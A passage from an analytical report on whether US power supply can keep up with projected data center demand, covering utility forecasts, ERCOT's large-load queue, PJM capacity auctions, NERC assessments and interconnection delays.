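The S&P figure is hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's 176 TWh for 2023. If both were right, data center consumption would have grown by 190 TWh in two years, while total US consumption grew by only about 216 TWh. S&P may be counting more kinds of facilities or estimating consumption from installed capacity. Its growth forecast of about 8 average gigawatts a year is less of an outlier.

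S&P's figures for Texas differ even more. In May, S&P Global (2026) put the state's data center demand at 13.5 GW for 2026. In July, S&P Global (2026) put demand in ERCOT's territory at 4 GW for the same year, rising to 8 GW by 2030. The 4 GW figure is closer to what ERCOT has observed, so the 13.5 GW is probably what sites could draw rather than their actual use. The 8 GW figure for 2030 looks too low because ERCOT had already approved about 9 GW of large loads by April 2026, even if some of those were crypto mines and factories.

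### Why the utilities' total is probably too high

Wilson and colleagues at Grid Strategies think utilities overstate data center growth by roughly 25 GW. Their main reason is that chip-based and project-based estimates are much lower. Removing the excess would reduce the national growth forecast from 166 to 141 GW.

One likely cause is duplicate requests. A utility usually can't see what its customer has told other utilities, so it has to guess how likely the project is to come to its territory. In the example of the 1 GW campus, three utilities that each put the chance at one in three would together add 1 GW to their forecasts, which is correct. But if each has been dealing with an enthusiastic developer and puts the chance at two in three, the national forecast includes 2 GW for a 1 GW campus. Each utility's guess is plausible on its own, so the error only appears when someone adds up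 the forecasts.

Some utilities discount requests heavily. Georgia Power's pipeline of prospective large loads grew from about 16 GW in 2023 to 69 GW in December 2025, according to Boston 25 News. Yet the Georgia Power forecast included in the national total shows peak demand rising by only 8 GW in five years. The utility's forecasting model allows for customers who choose another utility, cancel their projects or use less power than they expected. Some of the pipeline is also due after 2030.

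To calibrate such discounts, forecasters need to know what share of projects open, how late they open, how quickly their load rises and how much of their contracted capacity they end up using. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, note a lack of historical data on many of these new kinds of facility. If a utility guesses that 70 percent of projects will open, that those projects will reach 70 percent of their eventual load by a given year, and that they will end up using 70 percent of their contracted capacity, it would count only about a third of the requested load in that year, because the factors multiply.

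Timing alone could account for much of the near-term error. In October 2025, Cleanview's tracker listed sixteen data centers of about 1 GW or more due to open in 2026 and 2027, with combined demand of nearly 30 GW. About half had started construction. If all sixteen were complete and running at an 80 percent load factor, they would use an average of 24 GW, while EIA expects total average consumption to grow by about 17 GW over those two years. At least six of the data centers planned to build power plants on site, which may explain part of the difference, but many of the campuses will probably open late or fill slowly.

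The utilities' energy forecasts also look too high relative to their peak forecasts. Together, they imply that new load will average 96 percent of its peak (a load factor of 96 percent), while large data centers average about 80 percent. Winter heating explains some of the gap, since it raises yearly consumption without raising the summer peak. But Wilson and colleagues call load factors as high as 100 percent unrealistic, and suspect that some planners assume them.

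Forecasts may also overstate new load from industries other than data centers. The Texas forecast, for example, includes 8 GW from hydrogen production, whose federal support has become uncertain.

### Texas: 474 GW of requests

ERCOT's queue of large-load connection requests grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By June 2026 it had reached 474 GW, about 90 percent of it from data centers, ERCOT's chief executive Vegas (2026) told state senators in *ERCOT Update*. Peak demand on the Texas grid has grown far more slowly, from a record 85.5 GW in August 2023 to a new record of a little over 90 GW in the summer of 2026.

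Most of the requests were at a very early stage. Data Center Frontier gives ERCOT's breakdown for April 2026, when the queue totaled 445.8 GW.

| Stage in April 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
| Studies under ERCOT's review | 93.7 |
| Studies approved | 22 |
| Approved to draw power but not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |

Nearly three quarters of the load had no study, and about 1 percent was in operation. In June, Thomas Gleeson, chair of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, predicted that much of this demand would never arrive, according to National Law Review.

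The requests nonetheless affected official planning. In April, ERCOT's preliminary forecast showed peak demand reaching 368 GW in 2032, including more than 250 GW from large-load projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. ERCOT considered scaling the projects down by the share of earlier data centers that had started up as expected, but decided instead to rely on a stricter test of which projects are ready.

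#### How ERCOT sorted the requests

The test is part of Batch Zero, ERCOT's first combined study of loads of 75 MW or more. ERCOT used to study each project separately, under a system built for 40 to 50 projects. It now models competing projects together and works out how much power each can have in each year from 2028 to 2032.

In September 2026, ERCOT conditionally sorted the projects into three groups. National Law Review reports the totals, and the average sizes are calculated from them.

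| Group | Projects | Total | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW | 325 MW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | 809 MW |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW | 810 MW |

In Batch Zero, "base load" means projects whose earlier studies already settled how much power they can draw, although engineers normally use the term for demand that is present at all hours. ERCOT preserves the settled amount and uses it as the starting point for the new study, according to its *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). Studied loads have no settled amount, so they may receive less power than they asked for, or receive it later. Excluded projects must wait for a future batch, and ERCOT aims to start the next one around June 2027.

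The three groups add up to 496.5 GW rather than 474 GW, probably because the queue kept growing. The 474 GW was counted in June, and a preliminary sort that Vegas presented with data from 28 July already came to 498 GW. Even the September totals are approximate. *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports that ERCOT told the utility commission the 362 projects in the first two groups totaled 191.8 GW, although the group totals add up to 194.3 GW. ERCOT warned that the numbers would change.

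The July sort excluded 274 GW that had no qualifying study by the deadline and another 20 GW that had a study but lacked a computer model of how the site would behave during a grid disturbance. These projects aren't necessarily speculative, because some of the developers may have applied too late. In March, ERCOT was still processing 137 new requests totaling about 140 GW, and their developers had only until July to complete the studies.

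The projects that got furthest are also much smaller. Base loads average 325 MW, while studied and excluded loads average about 810 MW. This may be partly because data centers have grown quickly, so recent proposals are larger. It also costs developers little to request more capacity. Developers whose projects are moved from base load to studied load have to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. That would deter developers without funding, but it is less than 0.2 percent of what such a campus costs to build.

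The 66.4 GW of base load is therefore a much better guide than 474 GW, but it still counts permissions and plans, and is more than ten times the large load that ERCOT had seen operating in April. Projects can lose their place if they fail verification, which can include showing equipment purchase orders, land agreements and contracts with the companies that will use the site. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) also lets developers dispute their classification, so some load may be added to the base total.

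AEP Texas, one of the utilities in ERCOT's territory, had contracts for 41 GW of new load through 2030 as of early 2026, 88 percent of it for data centers and crypto mines. Data Center Frontier reports that the start dates depend on the availability of power. The national total of 166 GW includes a 53 GW rise in peak demand across all of ERCOT by 2030, of which about 18 GW comes from oil, gas, hydrogen and other industry. Either customers in AEP's territory will use much less power by 2030 than they have contracted for, or the ERCOT forecast in the national total is too low.

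### Demand hidden by connection delays

Measured growth may also understate demand. A finished data center waiting for a grid connection uses no grid electricity, so it doesn't appear in EIA's consumption figures. If power supply already limits AI, EIA's 10 average gigawatts for 2026 would partly reflect how much the grid can deliver rather than how much customers want.

There is some direct evidence of suppressed demand. When Texas paused new connections in August 2026, ERCOT (2026) counted 17 data centers and crypto mines that had been due to start drawing power by the end of the year. Their combined peak demand would reach 6.6 GW over five years. Developers elsewhere are turning to on-site generation, which is included in only 9 percent of the planned data centers that Wood Mackenzie tracks but a third of the planned capacity. Many of these projects' owners would presumably prefer a grid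 connection if they could get one soon.

PacifiCorp, a utility in the western states, no longer includes new data centers in its load forecast because it expects them to supply their own power. PJM planners, by contrast, were considering adjustments in late 2025 that could add up to 27 GW to the 2030 forecast.

Connection delays could hold back a substantial part of load growth. In April 2026, 22 GW of Texas load had passed its studies but did not yet have approval to draw power. If a quarter of that load had been built and ready to run at an 80 percent load factor, connecting it would have added roughly 4.4 average gigawatts, more than two fifths of the national growth EIA expects in 2026. The share that was ready may be much smaller, since many of these developers have yet to finish their buildings.

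About a third of approved load in Texas, 3.2 GW, wasn't operating, which is evidence against widespread suppression of demand by the grid. These developers had permission to draw power, so they were probably waiting for something else, such as construction or chips. If the grid were the main obstacle, approved sites should start using their approved power quickly. A single month's count isn't conclusive, because some approvals may have been only weeks old.

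High capacity prices in PJM are also weaker evidence of unmet demand than they appear. PJM buys capacity years in advance to meet a forecast, so an inflated data center forecast would raise the price too. The price, paid to power plants for being available at the peak, rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/2025 to $270 the following year, then reached a federally approved cap in three auctions in a row.

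Forecasters have underestimated demand before. In 2022, utilities expected national peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but the 2025 estimate of that growth was 25 GW. ERCOT's 2022 forecast put its 2030 peak at 85.2 GW, a level Texas passed in August 2023. Planners made these forecasts before the surge in requests, when they were used to flat demand, so the misses don't show that today's forecasts are also too low.

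Long waits for grid connections distort the two most quoted numbers: they hold down measured electricity consumption, and they inflate the connection queues by encouraging developers to apply in more places. A growing gap between requests and consumption could therefore mean that the grid is holding back real demand, that developers are filing more speculative requests, or both.

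## Whether yearly additions cover the projected load

At the 2026 pace, new power plants supply about as much extra energy as EIA expects the country to use, but only a third to just over half of the extra capacity utilities expect to need at peak demand. The gap is wider in PJM, whose territory includes Northern Virginia's data centers. The energy result looks better largely because EIA expects much slower growth than the utilities do.

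### The energy test

If 65 GW of new plants open in 2026, they will produce an average of about 13 GW. Closures will offset part of that. Owners closed 4.6 GW of plants in 2025. If such plants ran half the time, closing the same amount in 2026 would remove an average of about 2 GW, and closing all 11 GW scheduled for that year would remove between 5 and 6 GW. The net gain would therefore average 8 to 11 GW.

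EIA expects consumption to grow by 10 average gigawatts in 2026 and 7 in 2027, so the added supply and demand roughly match. The 2027 figure is the fairer comparison for plants added in 2026, because a plant that opens late in 2026 generates most of its first year's electricity in 2027.

Existing gas plants could easily cover a small deficit, since most stand idle for much of the year. If the 57 GW of gas plants from the 2002 boom are still in service, running them for an extra tenth of the year would supply 5.7 average gigawatts, nearly as much as EIA's expected growth in the whole commercial sector. A deficit of a few average gigawatts would therefore raise gas use and costs but wouldn't stop data centers from growing.

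### The peak test

The utilities forecast that summer peak demand will grow by 166 GW in five years, or 33 GW a year. Data centers account for about 18 GW of the yearly growth and everything else for 15 GW. At PJM's ratings, the 2026 additions would cover 10 to 18 GW of that yearly growth after subtracting plant closures.

The ceiling argument's formula would leave between minus 5 and plus 3 GW a year for AI. That would mean the country has almost no room for new data centers, yet they are opening and the grid is still meeting demand. Either the utilities' forecasts are too high or the existing system has spare capacity, and there is evidence for both.

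The calculation also understates solar's contribution, because it compares growth in the summer peak with PJM ratings that mostly reflect winter shortages. NERC's assessment for summer 2026 allows a rough correction. National Law Review's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card. But Read the Fine Print* (2026) reports that North America added more than 58 GW of capacity in a year, including 16.4 GW of solar, 14.7 GW of batteries, 6.7 GW of gas and 1.6 GW of wind, while about 8 GW retired. These four sources add up to only 39 GW, and the solar figure is well below the roughly 26 GW of solar capacity that opened in the United States alone over a similar period, so the figures for each source are probably estimates of what the plants will deliver at the summer peak.

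With solar included, the net gain was about 31 GW, close to the 33 GW that utilities expect to need each year. But if supply is tightest after sunset, solar contributes nothing and the gain falls to 15 GW, which is within the range implied by PJM's ratings. In places with a lot of solar, such as Texas and California, the evening figure is the better guide.

NERC found that every area had enough supply for a normal summer. The number of areas at elevated risk fell from six to three. Energy Central (2026) lists these as New England, the US Northwest and the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. NERC's director of reliability assessments warned against concluding that overall risk was declining, according to National Law Review. Even so, supply grew faster than risk in a year when data centers were expanding quickly. NERC also left out the old plants that the Department of Energy had ordered to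 stay open, so the actual supply margin was somewhat larger.

#### Why the tests disagree

One reason is that solar supplies most of the new energy but little of the capacity available on a winter evening. A bigger reason is that the energy test above uses EIA's forecast, while the peak test uses the utilities' forecasts.

The table below shows the results of both tests under both forecasts. The conversion from EIA's energy growth to peak growth uses an 80 percent load factor, which probably understates the peak a little because homes and offices use power less steadily than data centers. The table also counts all of EIA's expected commercial growth as data-center growth. The last three columns show total growth in demand if data centers grow half as fast as forecast, as fast as forecast, or twice as fast.

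| Test and forecast | Net supply added, 2026 | Demand growth, data centers at half | As forecast | Data centers at double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, EIA (average GW) | 8–11 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| Energy, utilities (average GW) | 8–11 | 25 | 32 | 46 |
| Peak, EIA (GW) | 10–18 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| Peak, utilities (GW) | 10–18 | 24 | 33 | 51 |

Yearly additions roughly pass both tests under EIA's forecast but fail both by a wide margin under the utilities' forecast. Supply would still fall short under the utilities' forecast if data center growth were halved, because the other 15 GW a year of peak growth would use up most or all of the new supply. Under EIA's forecast, doubling data center growth would produce a modest deficit that better use of existing plants might cover.

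EIA's figures are closer to metered load, but they could be low because the grid is already holding projects back. They also stop at 2027, and most of the load that utilities forecast is due after that.

### The regional test

The table below compares forecast peak growth with recent additions in three regions where developers are building data centers.

| Grid operator | Forecast peak growth per year | Accredited capacity added in the latest year |
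|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | 10.6 GW | about 8 GW |
| PJM (mid-Atlantic) | 6.0 GW | 0.5 GW |
| MISO (Midwest) | 3.2 GW | 1.3 GW |

The supply figures come from different kinds of records, so they are only roughly comparable. For Texas, FERC staff counted about 26 GW of new capacity in the year to summer 2026, according to National Law Review. The 8 GW figure assumes this capacity has the same 30 percent average rating as the national plan. FERC's national total of 75 GW is well above EIA's pace, so its Texas figure may be high too. The MISO figure is 3.6 GW of new capacity minus 2.3 GW of closures, from T&D World's *MISO Reports Sufficient Capacity for Winter 2026-2027* (2026).

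Yearly additions in Texas, MISO and PJM fall short of forecast load growth. If growth were half the forecast, additions would comfortably cover it in Texas and almost cover it in MISO, but would still fall far short in PJM. If growth were double the forecast, additions would fall far short in all three regions.

MISO also has spare capacity. Its auction drew offers of 134.7 GW for the coming winter, against expected peak demand of 113.4 GW. A region with that much surplus can add load faster than supply for several years.

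Texas peak demand has grown by only about 1.5 GW a year since 2023, so new plants have kept up with demand in summer. EIA had forecast that ERCOT's total demand would rise 14 percent in the first nine months of 2026, but it lowered that forecast as large loads connected more slowly than expected.

Winter demand is harder to cover. In *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem*, Life:Powered (2026) calculates that Texas added 63 GW of capacity between 2021 and 2026 but only 9.3 GW of dependable winter output, while expected winter demand rose by 13 GW. Life:Powered is an advocacy group, and its estimate for the coming winter depends heavily on how much power batteries deliver. If they deliver 26 percent of their capacity at the peak, as ERCOT assumed a year ago, the reserve margin falls from 10.1 to 6.7 percent. If they deliver 58 percent, as ERCOT now assumes, the margin stays at about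 10.1 percent.

The group notes that battery output averaged only 6 percent of capacity overnight during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. But demand that night was 70 to 75 GW, so ERCOT may not have needed more from the batteries. The low output doesn't show how much they could have delivered in a shortage.

Business Standard's *New York faces looming power shortage as data centre demand surges* reports that New York's grid operator expects a statewide shortfall of 225 MW in 2033, growing to more than 1,850 MW by 2036, partly because of aging plants and 2,700 MW of new large loads.

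### PJM's capacity auction

PJM's capacity auction shows how much supply PJM can secure for a future year, and at what price. PJM forecasts that year's peak demand and calculates how much accredited capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and so do customers who promise to cut their demand when PJM asks. PJM generally accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted seller the price at which supply meets the requirement. Sellers must be available during the year or pay penalties. The electricity itself is traded in separate PJM markets.

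*PJM ONCE AGAIN FAILED TO ACQUIRE THE CAPACITY IT SAYS IT NEEDS* (mestes) reports that the recent jump in prices raised total payments to between $14.7 billion and $16.4 billion in each of the last four auctions, up from between $2.2 billion and $3.9 billion in the low-priced auctions before them.

PJM's July 2026 auction, for the year starting June 2028, closed at the price cap of $325 per megawatt-day and fell 6,831 MW short of the requirement (PJM, 2026). The previous auction, in December 2025, fell about 6,500 MW short. These were the first two times that PJM as a whole had missed its requirement.

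The July shortage arose mainly because there were too few power plants. Sellers offered 139.6 GW and PJM bought 138.3 GW, so paying more would have secured at most another 1.3 GW from those offers. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in PJM's simulation of the auction without a price cap, the price was $554.72 and the total cost rose from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion.

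A gigawatt of capacity costs about $119 million a year at $325 per megawatt-day, and would cost about $202 million at the uncapped price. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of building a data center.

Only 525 MW of the capacity that PJM bought came from new plants and upgrades, while its peak demand forecast rose by about 2,000 MW from the previous auction. The total capacity bought rose by 3,700 MW, but mostly because PJM gave gas plants higher ratings and because existing plants that had skipped the previous auction took part.

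The 525 MW isn't good evidence of how much capacity high prices can bring in over the long run. PJM held the auction less than two years before the delivery year, so only plants that were already well advanced could offer capacity. The first high price came in July 2024, which left developers little time to respond. PJM is returning to auctions held three years before the delivery year.

#### What the shortfall means

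The missing 6,831 MW is about 4.4 percent of the total requirement. With this shortfall, PJM expects to run short of power more often than once in ten years. Whether it does in a given year depends on the weather and on how many plants break down.

Before cutting off customers, grid operators can ask the public to use less power, import power, and call on customers who have agreed to reduce demand. During and after Winter Storm Fern, operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two at the highest level, but none had to cut customers off to balance the grid, according to *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026). About a million people did lose power, but that was because ice brought down local lines. Robb, who heads NERC, called the storm a near miss and warned that a colder or longer one could have ended differently.

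The risk of power shortages rises steeply as supply falls further behind demand. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator modeled a worst case in which PJM has more than 13 days of shortages in 2030, over 100 times the reliability standard (DiGangi 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

The auction shortfall limits AI growth only if someone refuses or delays data-center connections, or cuts power to data centers first in an emergency. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for such emergency cuts in October 2026.

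PJM has tried to buy the missing capacity separately. Its one-time "backstop" purchase would offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of up to $555 per megawatt-day. FERC accepted the plan in September but suspended it until 28 February 2027, mainly because of disputes about who should pay, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). Plants would have until the 2032/2033 delivery year to open, so some could open four years after the shortfall they are meant to fill.

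#### Whether the forecast caused the shortage

PJM's independent market monitor, a firm that watches its markets for abuse, blames the high prices on forecast data center load. In a November 2026 report, it concluded that including this load accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the total cost of the last four auctions (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). The monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

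PJM's board refused, and the advocates asked FERC to step in by 8 December, the day before bidding was due to open. The board replied that buying less capacity would hurt reliability, though it accepted that data center demand was a root cause of the supply gap.

Overestimating peak demand by 4 or 5 percent would account for the entire July shortfall. An error of that size is plausible, given how much utilities may be overstating data center growth. But even then, PJM would have just enough capacity for 2028 and would still be adding very little, so it would face a shortfall within a year or two if load kept rising.

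### NERC's ten-year assessment

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) uses a more detailed version of the peak test. It compares planned capacity with demand in 23 areas of North America and simulates each area hour by hour for 2027 and 2029. It finds that 13 areas face problems over the next ten years. Nine are in the United States, including PJM, MISO, Texas, New York and New England. Georgia's area isn't among them.

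NERC rates an area high-risk if its planned plants would not meet the reliability standard, and elevated-risk if they would meet it but shortages would be likely in extreme weather. MISO, PJM, Texas and part of the Northwest reach high risk at some point within five years, according to Utility Dive.

NERC's assessment projects that summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW over ten years and winter peak demand by 245 GW. The summer figure is 69 percent above the previous year's forecast. It averages 22 GW a year, well below the 33 GW a year in the utilities' five-year forecasts, even though NERC's area includes Canada. The two forecasts use slightly different data. The gap is more likely to exist because utilities know about the projects customers want soon but few of the later ones than because growth will slow sharply after 2030, as the forecasts together imply.

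NERC reports that wind, solar and batteries added 23 GW of peak capacity between 2024 and 2025, while fossil fuel capacity fell by 21 GW, for a net gain of only 2 GW. The fossil decline is much larger than the closures EIA recorded, so part of it is probably a change in how planners rate plants that are still running. A NERC manager told Utility Dive that total capacity has also come in below projections two years in a row.

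NERC is most concerned about winter. Robb says wind, solar and batteries make up 7 percent of available capacity in winter, compared with 12 percent at the summer peak. His testimony gives the winter gap between new supply and new demand in 2035 as "62 megawatts", almost certainly a misprint for gigawatts.

For winter 2025–26, NERC expected peak demand to rise by 20 GW and supply by only 9.4 GW, according to Utility Dive, although a change in how NERC counted wind had removed 14 GW from supply. According to *Στο «κόκκινο» για χειμερινά μπλακ άουτ πολιτείες των ΗΠΑ, λόγω data centers*, a Greek news report from iEnergeia.gr, North America added more than 26 GW of winter capacity over the following year, including about 9 GW each of batteries and gas. That slightly exceeds the 24.5 GW a year that the ten-year winter forecast implies. The number of areas at elevated risk fell from seven to three,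 with only one of them, the Carolinas, in the United States.

The improvement depends on fuel. Walton (2026) reports in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could still run short of power if pipelines or power lines fail in extreme weather. Demand is also rising in 21 of the 23 areas, according to Skinner (2026) in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*.

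The January assessment uses data from July 2025, so it misses most of this. It was still the current edition on 22 October 2026, when a FERC official cited its 224 GW figure at a public meeting, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026).

### The Grid Strategies reply

In March 2026, Brooks and colleagues at Grid Strategies argued that NERC's assessment was too pessimistic about new plants, imports and demand. Four environmental groups that favor renewable energy paid for their review, which focuses on whether each region can meet its summer peak in 2030. The review finds that every region could if all its corrections to NERC's assessment hold.

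#### Which plants count

When NERC tests whether a region will have enough capacity, the only future plants it counts are those with a signed interconnection agreement. On that basis, three regions fall short in 2030: PJM, MISO and an area centered on Tennessee. Brooks and colleagues point out that many other plants are partway through their interconnection studies and could open by then. After allowing for projects that drop out, they find that these plants would close most of the gaps.

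The method's allowance for withdrawn projects looks too small. In PJM, developers had withdrawn 77 percent of the requests they filed between 2000 and 2019, so the method counts 23 GW of every 100 GW now in the queue as likely to connect by 2030. But only 14 percent of those earlier requests had led to operating plants by the end of 2024, and 8 percent were still waiting after at least five years. At that rate, only 14 GW of every 100 GW would open. This somewhat understates the likely total, because plants now in the queue have already survived part of the process and should do better than new requests.

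Events since March suggest that the objection holds in some regions more than others. NERC left out most plants in new fast-track programs and wrote that MISO's program would eliminate the region's reserve shortfall if the plants arrived on time. By mid-2026, MISO's outlook had improved, with forecast additions outpacing demand growth, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. PJM's July auction secured almost no new capacity for 2028. Projects in PJM's queue may still come online by 2030, but they will have to move quickly.

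#### Imports between regions

NERC counts imports only when a contract guarantees them, although regions often help each other without one. During Winter Storm Uri in 2021, MISO imported 13 GW and passed 5 GW of it to neighboring SPP. Brooks and colleagues also count the imports that regions received in past emergencies, which reduces some of the remaining projected shortages. In New England, imports and likely new plants together nearly eliminate the summer shortfall that NERC found.

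This objection is sound for a single region. Storms and heat waves rarely hit everywhere at once, and regions reach peak demand at different hours, so at least one usually has spare power. The objection is weaker against the national test, because imports only move capacity between regions. Past imports also came from neighbors with larger reserves than they may have in 2030. Fern covered the eastern two-thirds of the country, and a colder storm of that size could leave every neighbor short of power. New lines between regions would help, but the review concedes that the ones NERC has recommended are unlikely to open by 2030.

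#### Inflated load

The review also finds that NERC treats supply and demand unequally. NERC counts a data center in its forecast once the developer has made enough commitments to trigger planning studies, but it counts a power plant only after the plant's studies are finished and it has a signed agreement. This is the strongest objection, because the unequal treatment would bias the result toward a shortage even if every utility reported honestly.

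NERC replies that it already excludes speculative projects. John Moura, its director of reliability assessment, said that it takes "quite a bit of a haircut" on prospective data centers, according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* (2026). But NERC also acknowledges in the assessment that newer forecasts from Texas and PJM show some large projects slowing or not appearing in the near term, even as requests for later years keep growing.

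Brooks and colleagues test what would happen if data centers added two-thirds less to peak demand by 2030 than utilities expect. They remove the first third because chip makers may not be able to supply so many data centers, a reason that relies on TD Cowen's forecast of 65 GW. That forecast estimates AI load from chip supply, so it can't be used to determine how much load the grid could serve.

The review removes the second third by assuming that many data centers will run their own generators or batteries at peak demand. This assumption is based on an estimate that 30 percent of data centers may install equipment to cut their grid demand. The full reduction would require nearly all of those sites to stop drawing from the grid in the critical hours. Grid Strategies' own November 2025 report, which shares an author with the review, had estimated the likely overstatement at only about 25 GW.

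National peak demand would grow by 28 GW a year with 25 GW removed, or by 21 GW a year with 60 GW removed. At PJM's ratings, the 2026 additions come to 10 to 18 GW after closures, which wouldn't cover either figure. They would cover both on a summer afternoon when solar panels are still producing.

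## How fast new power plants get through the connection queue

Power plants that opened in the United States in 2025 typically did so more than five years after their developers asked to connect them to the grid. The delay is a serious limit in PJM, which paused reviews of ordinary new requests from 2022 to 2026. Nationally, though, developers hold draft or signed connection agreements for about ten times the capacity that opens in a year. Additions over the next few years will therefore depend more on what happens after developers sign than on how fast grid operators process requests.

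### From request to operation

In a region that follows Order 2023, FERC's current connection rules, a developer planning a 250 MW solar farm pays a $5,000 application fee and a $250,000 study deposit to join the generator queue, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), and shows that it controls at least 90 percent of the land. The grid operator accepts requests for 45 days, spends 60 days reviewing them with developers, and then has 150 days to study them together as a cluster.

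The cluster study divides the cost of grid upgrades among the plants, and each developer then either posts a larger deposit or leaves the queue. Those who stay sign connection agreements after a facilities study specifies the equipment needed.

After signing a connection agreement, the developer still needs permits, loans, equipment and a buyer for the power, and the owner of the local lines has to build the upgrades. The median time from agreement to operation was 35 months for plants that opened in 2024, up from 11 months in 2007, according to Rand, Manderlink and colleagues in *Queued Up* (2025), Berkeley Lab's yearly review of the queues.

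The studies often take longer than the official timetable suggests. PJM studied Transition Cycle 1, the first group of projects under its reformed process, in three rounds that averaged 120, 183 and 152 days, according to its *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). With the decision periods in between, the process took nearly two years from the start of the first round in January 2024 to agreements.

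### How one withdrawal affects the others

Suppose the solar farm, plant D, is one of four 250 MW plants that share the cost of a $100 million substation upgrade. Each plant's share is $25 million, or $100 per kilowatt (kW) of capacity. Then the developer of plant A loses its financing and leaves. The table shows what could follow if the upgrade is still needed.

| Plants in the cluster | Each plant's share | Cost per kW | Next to leave |
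|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $25 million | $100 | A, which lost its financing |
| 3 | $33 million | $133 | B, which can afford $120 |
| 2 | $50 million | $200 | C, which can afford $180 |
| 1 | $100 million | $400 | D, which can afford $300 |

Three of the four developers could afford the original price, but none of their plants gets built. But if the existing substation can handle three plants, the upgrade is no longer needed once A leaves, and the others owe nothing. The grid operator can't tell which case applies until it models the smaller group, so it has to redo the study while the remaining developers wait for a final price.

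MISO told FERC in 2021 that these restudies "often have a cascading effect" and significantly delay agreements (Heidari 2026, *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System*). Upgrade costs averaged $73 per kW for completed plants and $373 per kW for withdrawn plants. For the 250 MW solar farm, those rates come to about $18 million and $93 million.

Complete collapses like the one in the table are probably rare. In Heidari's simulation, losing 10 percent of projects made nearly all the others withdraw when each project shared costs with about 20 others. This did not happen when the remaining projects split the cost proportionally. Even so, Transition Cycle 1 shrank from 306 projects to 216 after the first round of studies and to 130 after the second, although some of the developers who left would have done so anyway.

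### What is in the queue and what gets built

At the end of 2025, the queues held 2,061 GW of proposed plants and batteries, 10 percent less than a year earlier, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of Berkeley Lab's July 2026 findings. That is far more than the country's existing capacity, but most of it will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had been withdrawn.

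Little of the queue turns into power plants each year. In 2025, 481 GW of projects entered the queue, 733 GW withdrew and at least 50 GW began operating, according to data from the tracking firm Interconnection.fyi reported in *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025* (Zhang and Talley, 2026). At that pace, building everything in the queue would take about 40 years.

Many requests are speculative or overlapping. Five battery projects of 1.3 GW each entered the Bonneville Power Administration's queue in the Pacific Northwest on the same day in November 2023, and all five had withdrawn by August 2026. Two had asked to connect at the same substation. Interconnection.fyi suspects that one developer was testing several versions of a single project, though Bonneville doesn't publish developers' names.

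A shrinking queue does not mean that fewer plants will open. In May 2026, 353 projects left PJM's old queue because PJM had required their developers to reapply under its new process. Totals also differ by source. S&P Global's count for June 2026, 1,740 GW, differs from others mainly because it covers fewer utilities and treats some combined solar and battery projects differently.

The 536 GW of capacity that had a draft or signed connection agreement at the end of 2025 is a better guide to near-term construction, but developers have historically withdrawn more than 40 percent of capacity even after signing. The median time from connection request to agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the median time from request to operation was over five years in the regions with data.

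### Whether the queue limits additions

The best evidence that the connection queue holds back new power plants comes from PJM. Its capacity price rose about ninefold in July 2024, but developers who wanted to respond by building plants generally couldn't get them studied until 2026. PJM expects its next large group of connection agreements in early 2027 and the one after that in 2028, according to T&D World's *PJM Fast-Tracks 700+ Energy Projects into First Reformed Grid Review*. These delays help explain why the July 2026 auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades.

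Grid Strategies estimated that PJM's slow connections would cost its customers up to $7 billion in 2026 by raising capacity prices, according to pv magazine's *More than 67 GW storage, 14 GW solar seek interconnection* (2026). Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, paid for the study.

PJM says its process isn't holding up new plants. Of the about 103 GW for which it has signed agreements since 2020, 23 GW has opened, 26 GW has withdrawn, and 54 GW needs nothing more from PJM but remains unbuilt, according to POWER magazine's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW*. PJM reports that developers name permits as their greatest obstacle. The head of a trade group for PJM's power producers instead stresses new transmission and contracts with data centers (Thomas, 2026, *In PJM, power developers are ready to build*).

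Even if developers built all 54 GW, PJM might still have a shortage. At PJM's ratings, 54 GW of solar would count as less than 4 GW, and 54 GW of four-hour batteries would count as about 31 GW. Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* describes more than 50 GW of solar, wind and batteries that can now connect, so the amount PJM would count is probably between those two figures.

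New York has a similar backlog of approved but unbuilt projects. More than 100 clean energy projects, totaling over 14 GW, have completed the state's connection process since 2019, but only 14 projects, totaling 4.6 GW, are under construction, according to *What's Delaying the Completion of Energy Projects in New York?* (2026) by NYISO, the grid operator. NYISO blames the delays on permits, financing, supply chains and changes in federal policy.

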